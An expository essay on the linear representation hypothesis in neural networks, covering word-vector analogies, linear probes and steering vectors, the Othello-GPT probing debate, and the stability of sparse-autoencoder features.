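# Linear concept representations: what a concept is, where it is found, what shape it has, and why it should be linear

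## What does it mean for a model to represent a concept linearly?

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks encode human-understandable concepts as directions in their activation spaces. An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes for an input at one place inside it. If the list has d numbers, it marks a point in a d-dimensional space, and a direction is an arrow along which that point can move. If the hypothesis holds for the concept of language, then moving the activation of an English text in a particular direction makes it more like the activation of the same text in French, and that direction is the same whatever the text is about.

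The linear representation hypothesis is attractive because, if it is true, linear algebra could be used both to interpret a model's behavior and to control it, as Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 papers from 2023 that use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis", 149 from 2024 and 447 from 2025. A substantial share of the papers they sorted use the hypothesis mainly as an assumption that justifies a method.

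### Arithmetic with words

The idea goes back at least to research on word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that a program learns for a word from the other words that appear near it in a large body of text. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig reported that pairs of words related in the same way differ by roughly the same vector. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) recounts that if you start with the vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the word vector nearest to the result is the one for "queen". The difference between the male word and the female word is about the same in both pairs, so a single vector seems to stand for gender.

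That paper also introduced the analogy test set that became standard. Each question has the form "a is to b as c is to what?" The program computes c − a + b from the words' vectors and picks the word whose vector makes the smallest angle with the result.

Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) designed the word vectors in *GloVe* to have such directions. In a corpus of 6 billion tokens (roughly, words), they found that "solid" was 8.9 times as probable near "ice" as near "steam", while "gas" was about 12 times less probable near "ice" than near "steam". "Water", which goes with both, had a ratio of 1.36. They then chose a training objective under which the difference between the vectors for "ice" and "steam" should reproduce these ratios, so that its dot product with the vector for "solid" should match the logarithm of 8.9, up to some correction terms. (The dot product of two vectors is the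 number you get by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results.) After training on 42 billion tokens, vectors of 300 numbers gave the correct answer to 75% of the 19,544 questions.

Two years later that figure looked much less general. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) noted that the standard test covers only 15 relations and that country–capital pairs make up 56.72% of its semantic questions. The paper introduced the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has 99,200 questions on 40 relations, divided equally among inflection (student, students), word formation (life, lifeless), dictionary relations such as synonymy, and encyclopedic facts. GloVe vectors scored 28.5% on BATS. The earlier 75% came from a separate training run, but the drop is larger when the same vectors are compared on both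 tests. Gladkova and colleagues trained their GloVe vectors on 5 billion tokens with the original settings, and these vectors scored 80.4% on the older test.

Accuracy also varies widely between relations. Gladkova and colleagues built another set of vectors from word counts, which did well and badly on the same relations as GloVe. Its best version scored 77% on capitals and 71% on regular plurals, but 3% on parts and wholes (car, engine) and 0% on animals and their shelters (fox, den). It scored only 25% on the male–female relation, which includes the king and queen example.

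A low score may mean that the relation is absent from the vectors, or that it is present in a form that subtraction and addition fail to retrieve. Gladkova and colleagues left both possibilities open. A high score can also be misleading, because the test excludes the three words of the question from the possible answers. When the arrow from a to b is short, the correct answer can be chosen mostly because it is close to c.

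Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, separately measured two properties that the standard analogy score combines. The first is whether the offsets from countries to capitals point in roughly the same direction. This may be true even for mismatched pairs, such as France–London and China–Ottawa, so it would give a direction for "country to capital" without showing which capital belongs to which country. The second is whether the correct pairs also differ by some regular transformation, which is needed to match each country with its capital. They concluded that the standard test is flawed, but that several popular sets of word vectors still encode linguistic regularities.

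### The vectors inside a language model

A word vector of this older kind is fixed, so "bank" has the same vector in every sentence. A language model computes new vectors for every text and uses them to predict the next token, which may be a word or a piece of one. Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it.

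Işık's (2026) Stanford lecture slides illustrate the addition with the name Michael Jordan. A layer multiplies the running vector by a matrix whose rows test for features such as "Michael" and "Jordan". If those features are present, another matrix produces a vector for "plays basketball". The layer adds this to the running vector, which then contains both the name and the fact that Jordan plays basketball.

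After the last layer, the vector at the final position encodes the text so far. This is the context embedding, λ(x) for a text x. The model also stores one unembedding vector γ(y) for each token y that it can output, with as many entries as the context embedding. LLaMA-2, the model on which Park and colleagues ran their experiments, has about 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary and so about 32,000 of these vectors. The dot product of λ(x) and γ(y) is the token's score, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

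P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′))

The sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. Taking exponentials makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes them add up to one. The odds between two tokens depend only on the difference between their scores. If "queen" scores 3 and "king" scores 1, the model gives "queen" e² (about 7.4) times the probability of "king", whatever the other tokens' scores are.

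So someone could look for a gender direction in a language model's space of contexts, in its space of output words, or in the residual stream at any earlier layer.

A feature is a unit of representation that researchers attribute to the model itself, whether or not people have a word for it. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a concept from activations. A steering vector is a vector added to an activation to change one concept in the model's output. Superposition means storing more features than a space has dimensions, along directions that are nearly orthogonal (close to right angles).

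*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) states the hypothesis as the claim that a layer represents a set of features as a weighted sum of vectors, one for each feature. This claim is fuller than "concepts are directions" because it also covers how several concepts share one activation, which is by addition.

### Three meanings of "linear"

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) traces the hypothesis to word vectors and to the linear probes of Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who showed in 2016 that features such as the presence of a cat or a dog are easier to extract from the deeper layers of vision models. In the work on word vectors, Mikolov and his colleagues compared differences between vectors, while a probe fits a boundary between two groups of vectors. Victor Veitch, in the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, said of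 the hypothesis that he had "quickly abandoned trying to decide whether or not it was true" and turned to what it means.

Park, Choe and Veitch found at least three meanings of "linear representation" in use. In the subspace sense, "queen" minus "king", "woman" minus "man" and all similar differences lie along one line, which represents the concept. In the measurement sense, a linear probe can read the concept from the activation. For instance, the log-odds that the model's output will be in French are a linear function of the activation. In the intervention sense, adding a suitable vector to the activation changes the concept without changing others, so the output can switch from English to French but keep its subject.

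These three descriptions are not equivalent, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose that four words lie along a line, with "man" at 0, "woman" at 1, "king" at 10 and "queen" at 11. The female word is 1 higher than the male word in both pairs, so the subspace reading holds perfectly. But no cutoff on the line separates the two male words from the two female words, so a probe that has to sort all four by gender fails.

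Now suppose each word has two coordinates, with "man" at (−1, 0), "woman" at (1, 5), "king" at (−1, 3) and "queen" at (1, −4). The sign of the first coordinate gives the gender, so a probe succeeds. But "woman" minus "man" is (2, 5) and "queen" minus "king" is (2, −7), which point in very different directions. Real word vectors can behave somewhat like this. *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes* (2020) describes word pairs whose differences look diverse. Its method assumes only that a flat boundary separates the two groups of words, which is weaker than assuming the differences are parallel, and it still recovers linguistic regularities.

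Reading a concept is also different from changing it. In an example from Park and colleagues, French text is disproportionately about men, so a probe for gender could also pick up language, because language helps predict gender. Steering with that probe's direction would change language along with gender, but the intervention reading requires a gender vector to leave language unchanged. A probe may also find information that the model never uses. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish the formation of a representation, when a feature becomes readable in an activation, from its use in later computation. Conversely, a vector that changes a concept may not be useful for reading it. If adding a vector turns English output into French, the rest of the network responds to that vector, but the activations for ordinary English and French texts may not differ along it.

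Lee and colleagues show that the gap narrows if the same vector v is used for the difference between two words, for changing activations and for reading them, all within one space. If v is "queen" minus "king", adding it to "king" gives "queen" by definition, and adding α times v to any activation raises that activation's dot product with v by α times the squared length of v. But the dot product rises this way for any vector, even a random one, and this algebra doesn't determine what the model will output afterwards. Park and colleagues do connect the readings to the output, with theorems that apply to the model's last layer.

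### All features, or some of them

The usual claim that networks represent features as directions doesn't specify how many features it covers. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith distinguished two interpretations. The strong hypothesis is that all features, or the vast majority, are directions. The weak hypothesis is that some or many are. Smith judged the weak hypothesis well supported by experiment and the strong one "much more speculative", because confirming that some features are directions, however many, doesn't show that the rest are.

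Lee and colleagues list several findings that count against the strong hypothesis. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that language models place the days of the week around a circle. Gated recurrent units, an older type of network, can encode a token's position in a concentric, onion-like arrangement. If even one of these is really a feature of the network and not a direction, the claim that all features are directions is false.

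The same cases are little evidence against the weak hypothesis, which is only that some features are directions and so is compatible with any number that are not. Smith's allowance for a "vast majority" partly protects the strong hypothesis too, since a few exceptions would no longer refute it. To refute it, someone would have to count the exceptions against a complete list of the features a network uses, which nobody has.

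A single uncontroversial direction is enough to make the weak hypothesis true, so it doesn't help predict whether the next concept or the next model will have one. Results on BATS had already varied from one relation to another, and results on language models vary too. According to the summary by Lee and colleagues, gender, plurals and translation have directions at the last layer of the smallest LLaMA-2 model, but no part–whole direction was found. They doubt that the weak version should be called a hypothesis, and they propose that every claim of linearity specify the model, the place inside it, the feature and the data. This seems right, and it means that finding a gender direction at the last layer of one model is weak support for a method that relies on, say, an honesty direction in the middle of another.

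This leaves four questions. What counts as a concept, and does a researcher choose it in advance or find it in the model? In which space, at which layer and at which token is it represented? Is its shape a single line or something larger or curved, and how should the angles between concepts be measured? And why should the representation be linear, given that nobody programs a network to arrange its activations that way?

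## How do researchers say what a concept is?

Two studies can both report a gender direction but mean different things by gender, in which case neither result is much evidence about the other. Park and colleagues looked at pairs of nouns such as "king" and "queen". A study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet looked instead at gender bias in sentences such as "I asked the nurse a question, and ...", as Lee and colleagues point out.

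Researchers who name a concept before looking inside the model usually define it with pairs of words or texts that differ only in that concept, with labels on a dataset, or with a list of attributes that its members share.

### Pairs that differ in one thing

Park and colleagues define a concept as any factor of variation that you can change in isolation. Language and gender are both concepts in this sense, because you can turn an English sentence into a French one and keep its meaning, or turn a sentence about a man into one about a woman and keep its language. In the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch added that these concepts don't need to have "an ontological status for the model". They are differences that people can articulate, and the model may or may not contain anything that corresponds to them.

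Formally, a concept is a latent variable W, a quantity that nobody observes directly. The context X (the text so far) influences W, and W influences the output Y (the next word). If the context is about a woman, W is probably 1 ("female"), which makes "queen" more likely than "king" as the next word. Park and colleagues consider only concepts with two values and order the values, so that male⇒female and female⇒male have opposite signs.

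They also assume that the value of W can be read from the output word, so that "king" always means W = 0. A researcher can then specify the concept without observing W, by listing pairs of words that differ only in the value of W. Gender is then the set of pairs (man, woman), (king, queen) and so on. These are called counterfactual pairs, because the second word is what the output would have been if W had been different and everything else the same.

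Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values gives a well-defined output. Gender and language are causally separable because there is a word for each combination of male or female with English or French: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not causally separable, because the output would have to be both French and Russian, and no word for "king" is both.

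Causal separability depends on which combinations of concepts are possible, however rare they are. If nearly all French text were about men, French would still have words for women, so gender and language would still be causally separable.

This definition is precise enough for proofs. Because only score differences affect the odds, the logarithm of the odds of "queen" against "king" is the dot product of the context embedding with γ(queen) − γ(king). If this difference and those for "woman" and "man" and every other such pair are positive multiples of one vector, then the sign of the context embedding's dot product with that vector shows whether the model favors the female or the male word in any of these pairs.

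Park and colleagues tested whether the differences are parallel for 27 concepts in LLaMA-2. Twenty-two came from the BATS analogy set, four were pairs of languages, and one was how common a word is. For each pair of words, they averaged the differences of all the other pairs for the same concept and measured how far the left-out pair's difference pointed along that average. They did the same with 100,000 random pairs. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the real pairs were substantially better aligned than the random ones. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part.

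In practice, few pairs differ in exactly one respect. For example, the word pairs used to find a direction for frequency include "bad" and "terrible", but "terrible" is also the stronger word. The resulting direction may therefore partly represent intensity.

Matched pairs are even harder to find for images. A handwritten "2" and a handwritten "3" differ in style and stroke width as well as in the number, and researchers can rarely find two images that match in every other respect. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) takes a set of images of each number and pairs them so that the total distance between the paired activations is as small as possible. This gives good pairs only if images that are close together in the model's space also resemble each other in everything except the number. The method therefore relies on an assumption about the geometry of the same space that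 the pairs are meant to help study.

Many concepts have no natural opposite. Researchers used a method that learns directions without labels to find a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. Strengthening it makes the model generate text about the bridge. But no text pairs with "Golden Gate Bridge" the way "queen" pairs with "king". Lee and colleagues note that a later extension of the framework to categories, such as mammals within animals, only partly solves this problem.

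*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a workaround for 58 concepts, among them "Dog", "Origami" and "Volcanoes". A language model writes one short passage that strongly hints at the concept and another, similar in wording and length, that hints at something neutral and unrelated. A passage for "Dog" might mention floppy ears and chasing toys. This method produces a pair for almost any concept, but the difference between the two passages also depends on the subject of the second one. Contrasting a dog with an umbrella gives a different result from contrasting it with a lamp, and there is no reason based on the concept of a dog to choose one over the other.

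### Labels on a dataset

A researcher who trains a probe collects inputs, which don't need to come in pairs, and gives each one a label for the probe to predict. The concept is whatever rule assigns the labels. The labels can take two values (a film review is positive or negative), several, or a continuous range, such as the latitude of a city. The concept doesn't need an opposite, since the label can be "mentions the Golden Gate Bridge" or "doesn't mention it".

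What this lets you measure is how accurately a linear probe predicts the labels of inputs that it wasn't trained on, at any layer.

The disadvantage of using labels is that a probe can learn correlations in the dataset, so a probe for gender can end up detecting French. Word pairs avoid this problem because "king" and "queen" are both English, so the difference between them doesn't depend on how language and gender are correlated. A probe for the Golden Gate Bridge could similarly rely on mentions of San Francisco, unless the researcher adds enough texts about the rest of the city. Two research groups that label different texts may therefore use the same name for different concepts.

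### Things that share attributes

Neither pairs nor labels say how concepts relate to one another. A probe for "bird" and a probe for "eagle" are two separate classifiers, and nothing about them implies that every eagle is a bird. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, addresses this with a definition from formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that starts from a table of objects and their attributes. Here is a small one, simplified from real zoology:

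| | has feathers | can fly | has talons | swims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eagle | yes | yes | yes | no |
| sparrow | yes | yes | no | no |
| penguin | yes | no | no | yes |
| trout | no | no | no | yes |

A concept is a set of objects paired with a set of attributes. The objects are all those that have every attribute in the set, and the attributes are all those that every object in the set shares. For example, {eagle, sparrow} with {has feathers, can fly} is a concept. The sparrow alone doesn't form a concept, because the eagle also has all of the sparrow's attributes.

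One concept is then a kind of another if its set of objects is contained in the other's. The concept that covers only the eagle is a kind of {eagle, sparrow}, which is a kind of {eagle, sparrow, penguin}, the set of feathered things. The narrower concept has all the attributes of the broader one, and more.

Combining two concepts with "and" means taking the objects that belong to both. Here, the penguin is the only object that has feathers and swims, so the combined concept contains only the penguin, and its attributes are feathers and swimming.

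"Or" is less like its everyday meaning, because it gives the narrowest concept that covers both of the original ones. The eagle and the penguin have only feathers in common, and the sparrow has feathers too, so "eagle or penguin" includes all three birds. A system in which every collection of concepts has an "and" and an "or" of this kind is called a complete lattice, which gives Xiong's hypothesis its name.

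Xiong connects this to directions by giving each attribute a direction and a cutoff. An object has the attribute if the dot product of its vector with the direction reaches the cutoff. Each attribute therefore defines a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A concept with several attributes is the region where their half-spaces overlap, so only the attributes have directions. The Golden Gate Bridge fits this definition more easily than one based on word pairs, because it is an object with attributes such as being a bridge and being in California.

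Xiong proves that the concepts obtained in this way always form a complete lattice. This follows from the definitions and is not a discovery about language models. Any choice of vectors, directions and cutoffs produces a yes-or-no table, and Xiong notes in the proof that the rest is a standard result once the table is fixed, so even random directions would give a lattice. Researchers need experiments to find out whether the table read from a model's activations is the correct one.

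Xiong used five groups of words from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by the relation "is a kind of". The largest groups have more than 7,000 objects each. WordNet doesn't list attributes, so Xiong used GPT-4o to choose them (100 for the animals) and to fill in the tables of which objects have which attributes. Xiong then estimated a direction and a cutoff for each attribute in three other language models. The vector for each object is an average of the model's last layer over the tokens of a word and over its synonyms.

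The measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted yeses that are correct with the share of true yeses that the method finds. Scores for recovering the tables were between 70% and 83%, compared with 45% to 50% for random directions. They were higher for animals, plants and food than for events and kinds of thought. Scores for recovering WordNet's "is a kind of" relations were between 57% and 77%, higher than those of a simpler method based on averages in 14 of 15 combinations of model and word group.

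The attributes can therefore be read fairly well, at least as GPT-4o assigned them. But they are still dataset labels, and attributes that occur together are hard to separate. Nearly everything with feathers also lays eggs, so a direction for feathers estimated from such a table may be closer to a direction for birds.

The evidence on "and" and "or" is harder to interpret, because Xiong's scoring formulas seem to be the wrong way round for the definitions they are supposed to test. An object that belongs to two concepts must have the attributes of both, as the penguin does. But the formula for "and" gives each attribute the lower of the two concepts' scores. If "feathered" scores 1 for feathers and 0 for swimming, and "swimmer" scores the reverse, their combination scores 0 for both. The higher score would be the natural choice, but the paper uses that for "or". Xiong still reports that these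 operations rank the right WordNet terms higher than the baselines do.

Xiong also acknowledges that cyclical concepts, such as the months of the year, may not fit a scheme built from straight directions and cutoffs.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

In 2022 and 2023, researchers reached opposite conclusions about the same network because they labeled the same board game positions differently.

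*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of Othello made of random legal moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change color. The transformer's input was only the list of squares played, such as "A4", without the rules or a picture of the board. Even so, its top-ranked move was illegal just 0.01% of the time.

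To find out whether the network tracked the position, Li and colleagues labeled every square as black, white or empty after each move, and trained probes to predict these labels from the activations. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer, only slightly better than the 27% to 29% for probes on a network with random weights. A non-linear probe, a small network with one hidden layer, was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

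The activations therefore contained this information, and the network used it. When Li and colleagues altered the activations until the non-linear probe decoded a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to ones that were legal on the new board. They concluded that any representation of the board "does not have a simple linear form". At the time, this was a serious counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis.

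In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Neel Nanda describes how he came to doubt that the network represents discs as black or white. He found a neuron that seemed to detect a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2, but only on odd-numbered moves. On even-numbered moves it detected the same squares with the colors swapped. This fits the task, because the network predicts both players' moves, and flipping the color of every disc turns Black's legal moves into White's. The next move therefore depends on whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is.

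Nanda then trained a linear probe on the odd-numbered moves alone, and it was almost perfectly accurate. It also worked reasonably well on the even-numbered moves once he reversed its answers.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the trained network from the original study and changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty". With the old black and white labels, linear probes were 62% to 75% accurate, depending on the layer. Always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game would have scored 62%. With the new labels, accuracy was 91% at the start of the network, reached 99% by the middle and peaked at 99.6%, slightly above the 98.7% peak of the non-linear probe for black and white.

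A little arithmetic shows how this can happen. Let m be 1 if the disc on a square belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. The color of the disc is m × t, which is 1 for black and −1 for white. Suppose the network stores m along one direction and t along another. Black discs are then at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). These points are the corners of a square, with each color at diagonally opposite corners, so no straight line can separate black from white.

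A linear probe for color will do badly here, even though both factors are linear. A non-linear probe can compute their product, and Nanda suspects that the original probe did. Linear probes reached 75% accuracy with the old labels, probably in large part because of empty squares. Li and colleagues point out that whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves played, so a probe can predict occupancy without any information about color.

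Linear probes worked in the follow-up because they predicted ownership ("mine" or "yours") instead of color. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) summarizes this result as showing that linear probes work "if trained slightly differently". Both sets of measurements stand, since this network represents ownership linearly but not color, and Nanda and colleagues say that their results do not contradict the earlier ones. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that "mine" and "yours" work with a linear probe even in a network with a single layer.

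If researchers can keep changing the labels until a linear probe succeeds, no failed probe will ever count against linearity. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of label can be arbitrary. The gravitational force between two objects depends on the square of the distance between them, so a network that calculates this force might have a neuron whose value is the squared distance. That neuron could be described as either a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of its square.

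For Othello, the answer seems less arbitrary to me than that example suggests, because the probe's accuracy is not the only evidence for the new labels. Some of the network's attention heads (the parts that carry information between positions in the sequence) attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's. The new directions also work for steering. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations to change the owner of a disc, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, against 2.72 with no intervention and 0.12 with the original study's more complicated editing method. According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the non-linear probe was doing its own computation on top of a linear representation, while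 Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both studies, had thought the representation was really non-linear.

A failed linear probe is evidence only about the labels it was trained on, and the right labels may be ones nobody thought to try. People see an Othello board in terms of black and white. Nanda came across the alternative, labelling pieces as the current player's or the opponent's, by examining individual neurons.

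## Can the concepts be read from the model instead of chosen in advance?

Researchers can look in the activations for features that the model seems to use and name them afterwards, instead of choosing concepts first and then testing for them. This could avoid mistakes like labeling Othello discs black and white, and it could reveal concepts that people have no word for. But this approach needs a definition of "feature" that doesn't depend on human labels.

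### What counts as a feature

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three definitions of a feature and saw a problem with each. The first counts any function of the input as a feature. This is too broad, because "cat plus car" would be a feature just as "cat" and "car" are, though it looks like a mixture of the two. The second counts only properties of the input that people can understand. This would exclude anything a network discovers before people do, such as a chemical structure that helps it predict how proteins fold.

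Under the third definition, a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curve detectors, which appear in many vision models, would qualify. Elhage and colleagues wrote their paper with this definition in mind but called it "slightly circular". It's hard to tell whether a network is large enough without checking that each feature has its own neuron, which requires already knowing what the features are. The definition also limits what a test of linearity can show. A neuron's value is one coordinate of the activation, so any feature defined this way lies along a direction in the larger network. A test can only check whether a smaller, real network also stores the feature along a direction.

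Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the 2022 definition of a linear representation had confused two claims. The first is that each feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features add together when several are present, and that a feature's vector gets longer as the feature gets more intense. Olah considered the second claim more important, and it allows features with several dimensions. But if a feature is a circle, each point on it gives a direction with its own fixed meaning, and counting those directions as features would make the number of features infinite. Olah wasn't confident that any of these definitions would last.

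Much of the research since 2022 instead treats the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds as the model's features.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

The procedure assumes that each activation h is a sum, which Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, write as:

h = b + x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

Here b is a fixed vector called the bias, Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and the coefficient xᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. Researchers can observe only h, so they have to estimate both the directions and the coefficients from many activations.

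A sparse autoencoder is a small network that does this in two steps, here in the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder (the first line) turns the activation into a list of coefficients z, usually many more than the activation has entries. The function σ sets many of them to zero and leaves none negative. The decoder (the second line) multiplies each coefficient by a learned direction, which is a column of W_dec, and adds up the results. Together, the learned directions are called a dictionary, and each direction with its coefficient is one unit of it. In the original design, training minimizes:

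‖h − ĥ‖² + α(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the real one. The second is the sparsity penalty, and α sets its weight. Training usually keeps every direction at length one, because otherwise longer directions with smaller coefficients would lower the penalty without changing the rebuilt activation. A newer design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest coefficients.

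The reconstruction loss alone can't determine the directions. For any invertible matrix B, we can replace the directions W with the mixtures WB and the coefficients x with B⁻¹x without changing the reconstruction, since (WB)(B⁻¹x) = Wx.

Suppose a model stores "starts with L" along (1, 0) and "is the word lion" along (0, 1), and the activation for "lemon" is (3, 0). A dictionary with these two directions needs the coefficients 3 and 0, which add up to 3. A dictionary with both directions turned by 45 degrees also reconstructs the activation exactly, but needs two coefficients of about 2.12, which add up to 4.24. The first dictionary therefore has the lower penalty.

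Yao and colleagues note that penalizing each coefficient separately limits how the coefficients can be mixed. Only reordering them or changing their signs always leaves the penalty unchanged. But two quite different dictionaries can still have equal or nearly equal losses on a particular set of activations, and the paper accepts that sparsity generally doesn't remove the ambiguity.

### Splitting, absorption and error

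The dictionary with the lowest penalty may also differ from the model's own. The word "lion" has both features in the example, so its activation might be (3, 3). With the model's own directions, its coefficients add up to 6. If we keep (1, 0) but replace the second direction with the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), "lion" needs only a single coefficient of 4.24, and "lemon" still needs only 3. The penalty is lower, but the unit for "starts with L" is now inactive on "lion". This is called feature absorption. The specific unit now covers some of the general unit's cases, so the general unit has exceptions that nobody would guess from its name.

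Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied the first letters of words in Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma models. First letters are a good test because the right answer is always known. They trained linear probes that could use only k units of the dictionary. When k rose from one to two, the probe's F1 score jumped for the letter L but hardly changed for N. They took this as a sign that the feature for L had split, meaning that one unit in a small dictionary corresponds to two or more in a larger one. Splitting was more common in sparser dictionaries. Absorption was more common in dictionaries that were sparser or had more units, so adding units to find missing features seems to make absorption worse.

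Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether any dictionary could be a complete list of indivisible features. They moved units from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some replaced similar existing units, but others improved the smaller autoencoder's performance, so it had been missing information. They then trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions found by the first. Many of these directions were combinations of units from a smaller dictionary, as a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge might be a combination of "bridge" and "San Francisco". The small dictionaries were incomplete and the large ones contained compounds, so it is doubtful that there is a correct size in between.

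Sparse autoencoders also leave part of each activation unexplained. In the main experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, on the language model GPT-2, the autoencoders accounted for about 89% of the variance in the activations. Some of the rest may come from rare features. In *Circuits Updates*, Olah described a dictionary of 13 million features from the model Claude, which had units for some of San Francisco's neighborhoods. Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections, and Olah guessed that there were at least a hundred of these per neighborhood. That would suggest at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary contained.

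Missing rare features may not fully explain the error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. Larger autoencoders mostly had high error in the same contexts as smaller ones. The paper suggests that the part of the error that can't be predicted linearly may be different in kind from the rest. Searching for better coefficients each time the autoencoder runs reduced this part only very slightly, so it probably doesn't come mainly from a poor encoder.

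### Training the same autoencoder again

If the learned units are the model's own, a second sparse autoencoder trained on the same model should learn them too. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported that two sparse autoencoders trained on the language model Llama 3 8B from different random starting values shared only about 30% of their features.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 units. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting values. They counted two units as a match if the cosine of the angle between their directions was at least 0.7. A unit was stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. The table shows their results for several autoencoder designs. The last, JumpReLU, learns a separate activation threshold for each unit.

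| Design | Active units per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Sizable groups of both stable and unstable units appeared in every combination of model, layer and dictionary size tested with TopK. More training helped at first, but about 8% of the units in the main setup were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

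In spaces with hundreds of dimensions, unrelated directions rarely have a cosine as high as 0.7, so this is a reasonable threshold for calling two directions the same, even though it allows an angle of about 46 degrees. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, randomly rotated one dictionary and found that none of its units still matched a unit in the other. Before the rotation, matched units were mostly active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90.

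Lim and colleagues used a smaller language model, Pythia-70m, with three training runs for each setting. The share of units that were stable across all three runs was 64.2% with 64 active units per token, 55.7% with 128, and only 3.4% with 256. With 256, most units were never active, but only about 16% of the rest were stable. The share of stable units therefore depends heavily on a setting the researcher chooses. All the runs saw the data in the same order, which probably made their units easier to match.

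Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable units together cover nearly the same subspace (a lower-dimensional slice of the activation space) in each run, although their individual directions differ, so the units aren't just noise. It looks as if directions can still be mixed freely in one part of the space. They reproduced the effect with artificial activations built exactly as the additive model assumes, from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty were generic directions, and the autoencoders recovered them almost perfectly every time. The other 20 all lay in one plane, and each had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. So even if a model's features are directions, a sparse autoencoder may not find all of them.

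Features that are stable across runs can still be wrong. In the "lion" example, the dictionary with absorption has a lower penalty, so every run could make the same mistake.

### Is a dictionary useful anyway?

Despite their own result, Leask and colleagues say that sparse autoencoders may still be useful tools and that researchers could choose the dictionary size that suits their task, though whether this is right depends on the task.

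Instability seems to do little harm when a dictionary is used to approximate what a model computes. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off some of the stable units in the GPT-2 autoencoder and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, because unstable units are rarely active. Removing the stable units damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much more. They also built a new dictionary from the units that recurred most often across many runs. After some further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and was competitive on a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. Steering doesn't depend on a unique dictionary either, since strengthening Claude's Golden Gate Bridge direction works whether or not that direction can be divided further.

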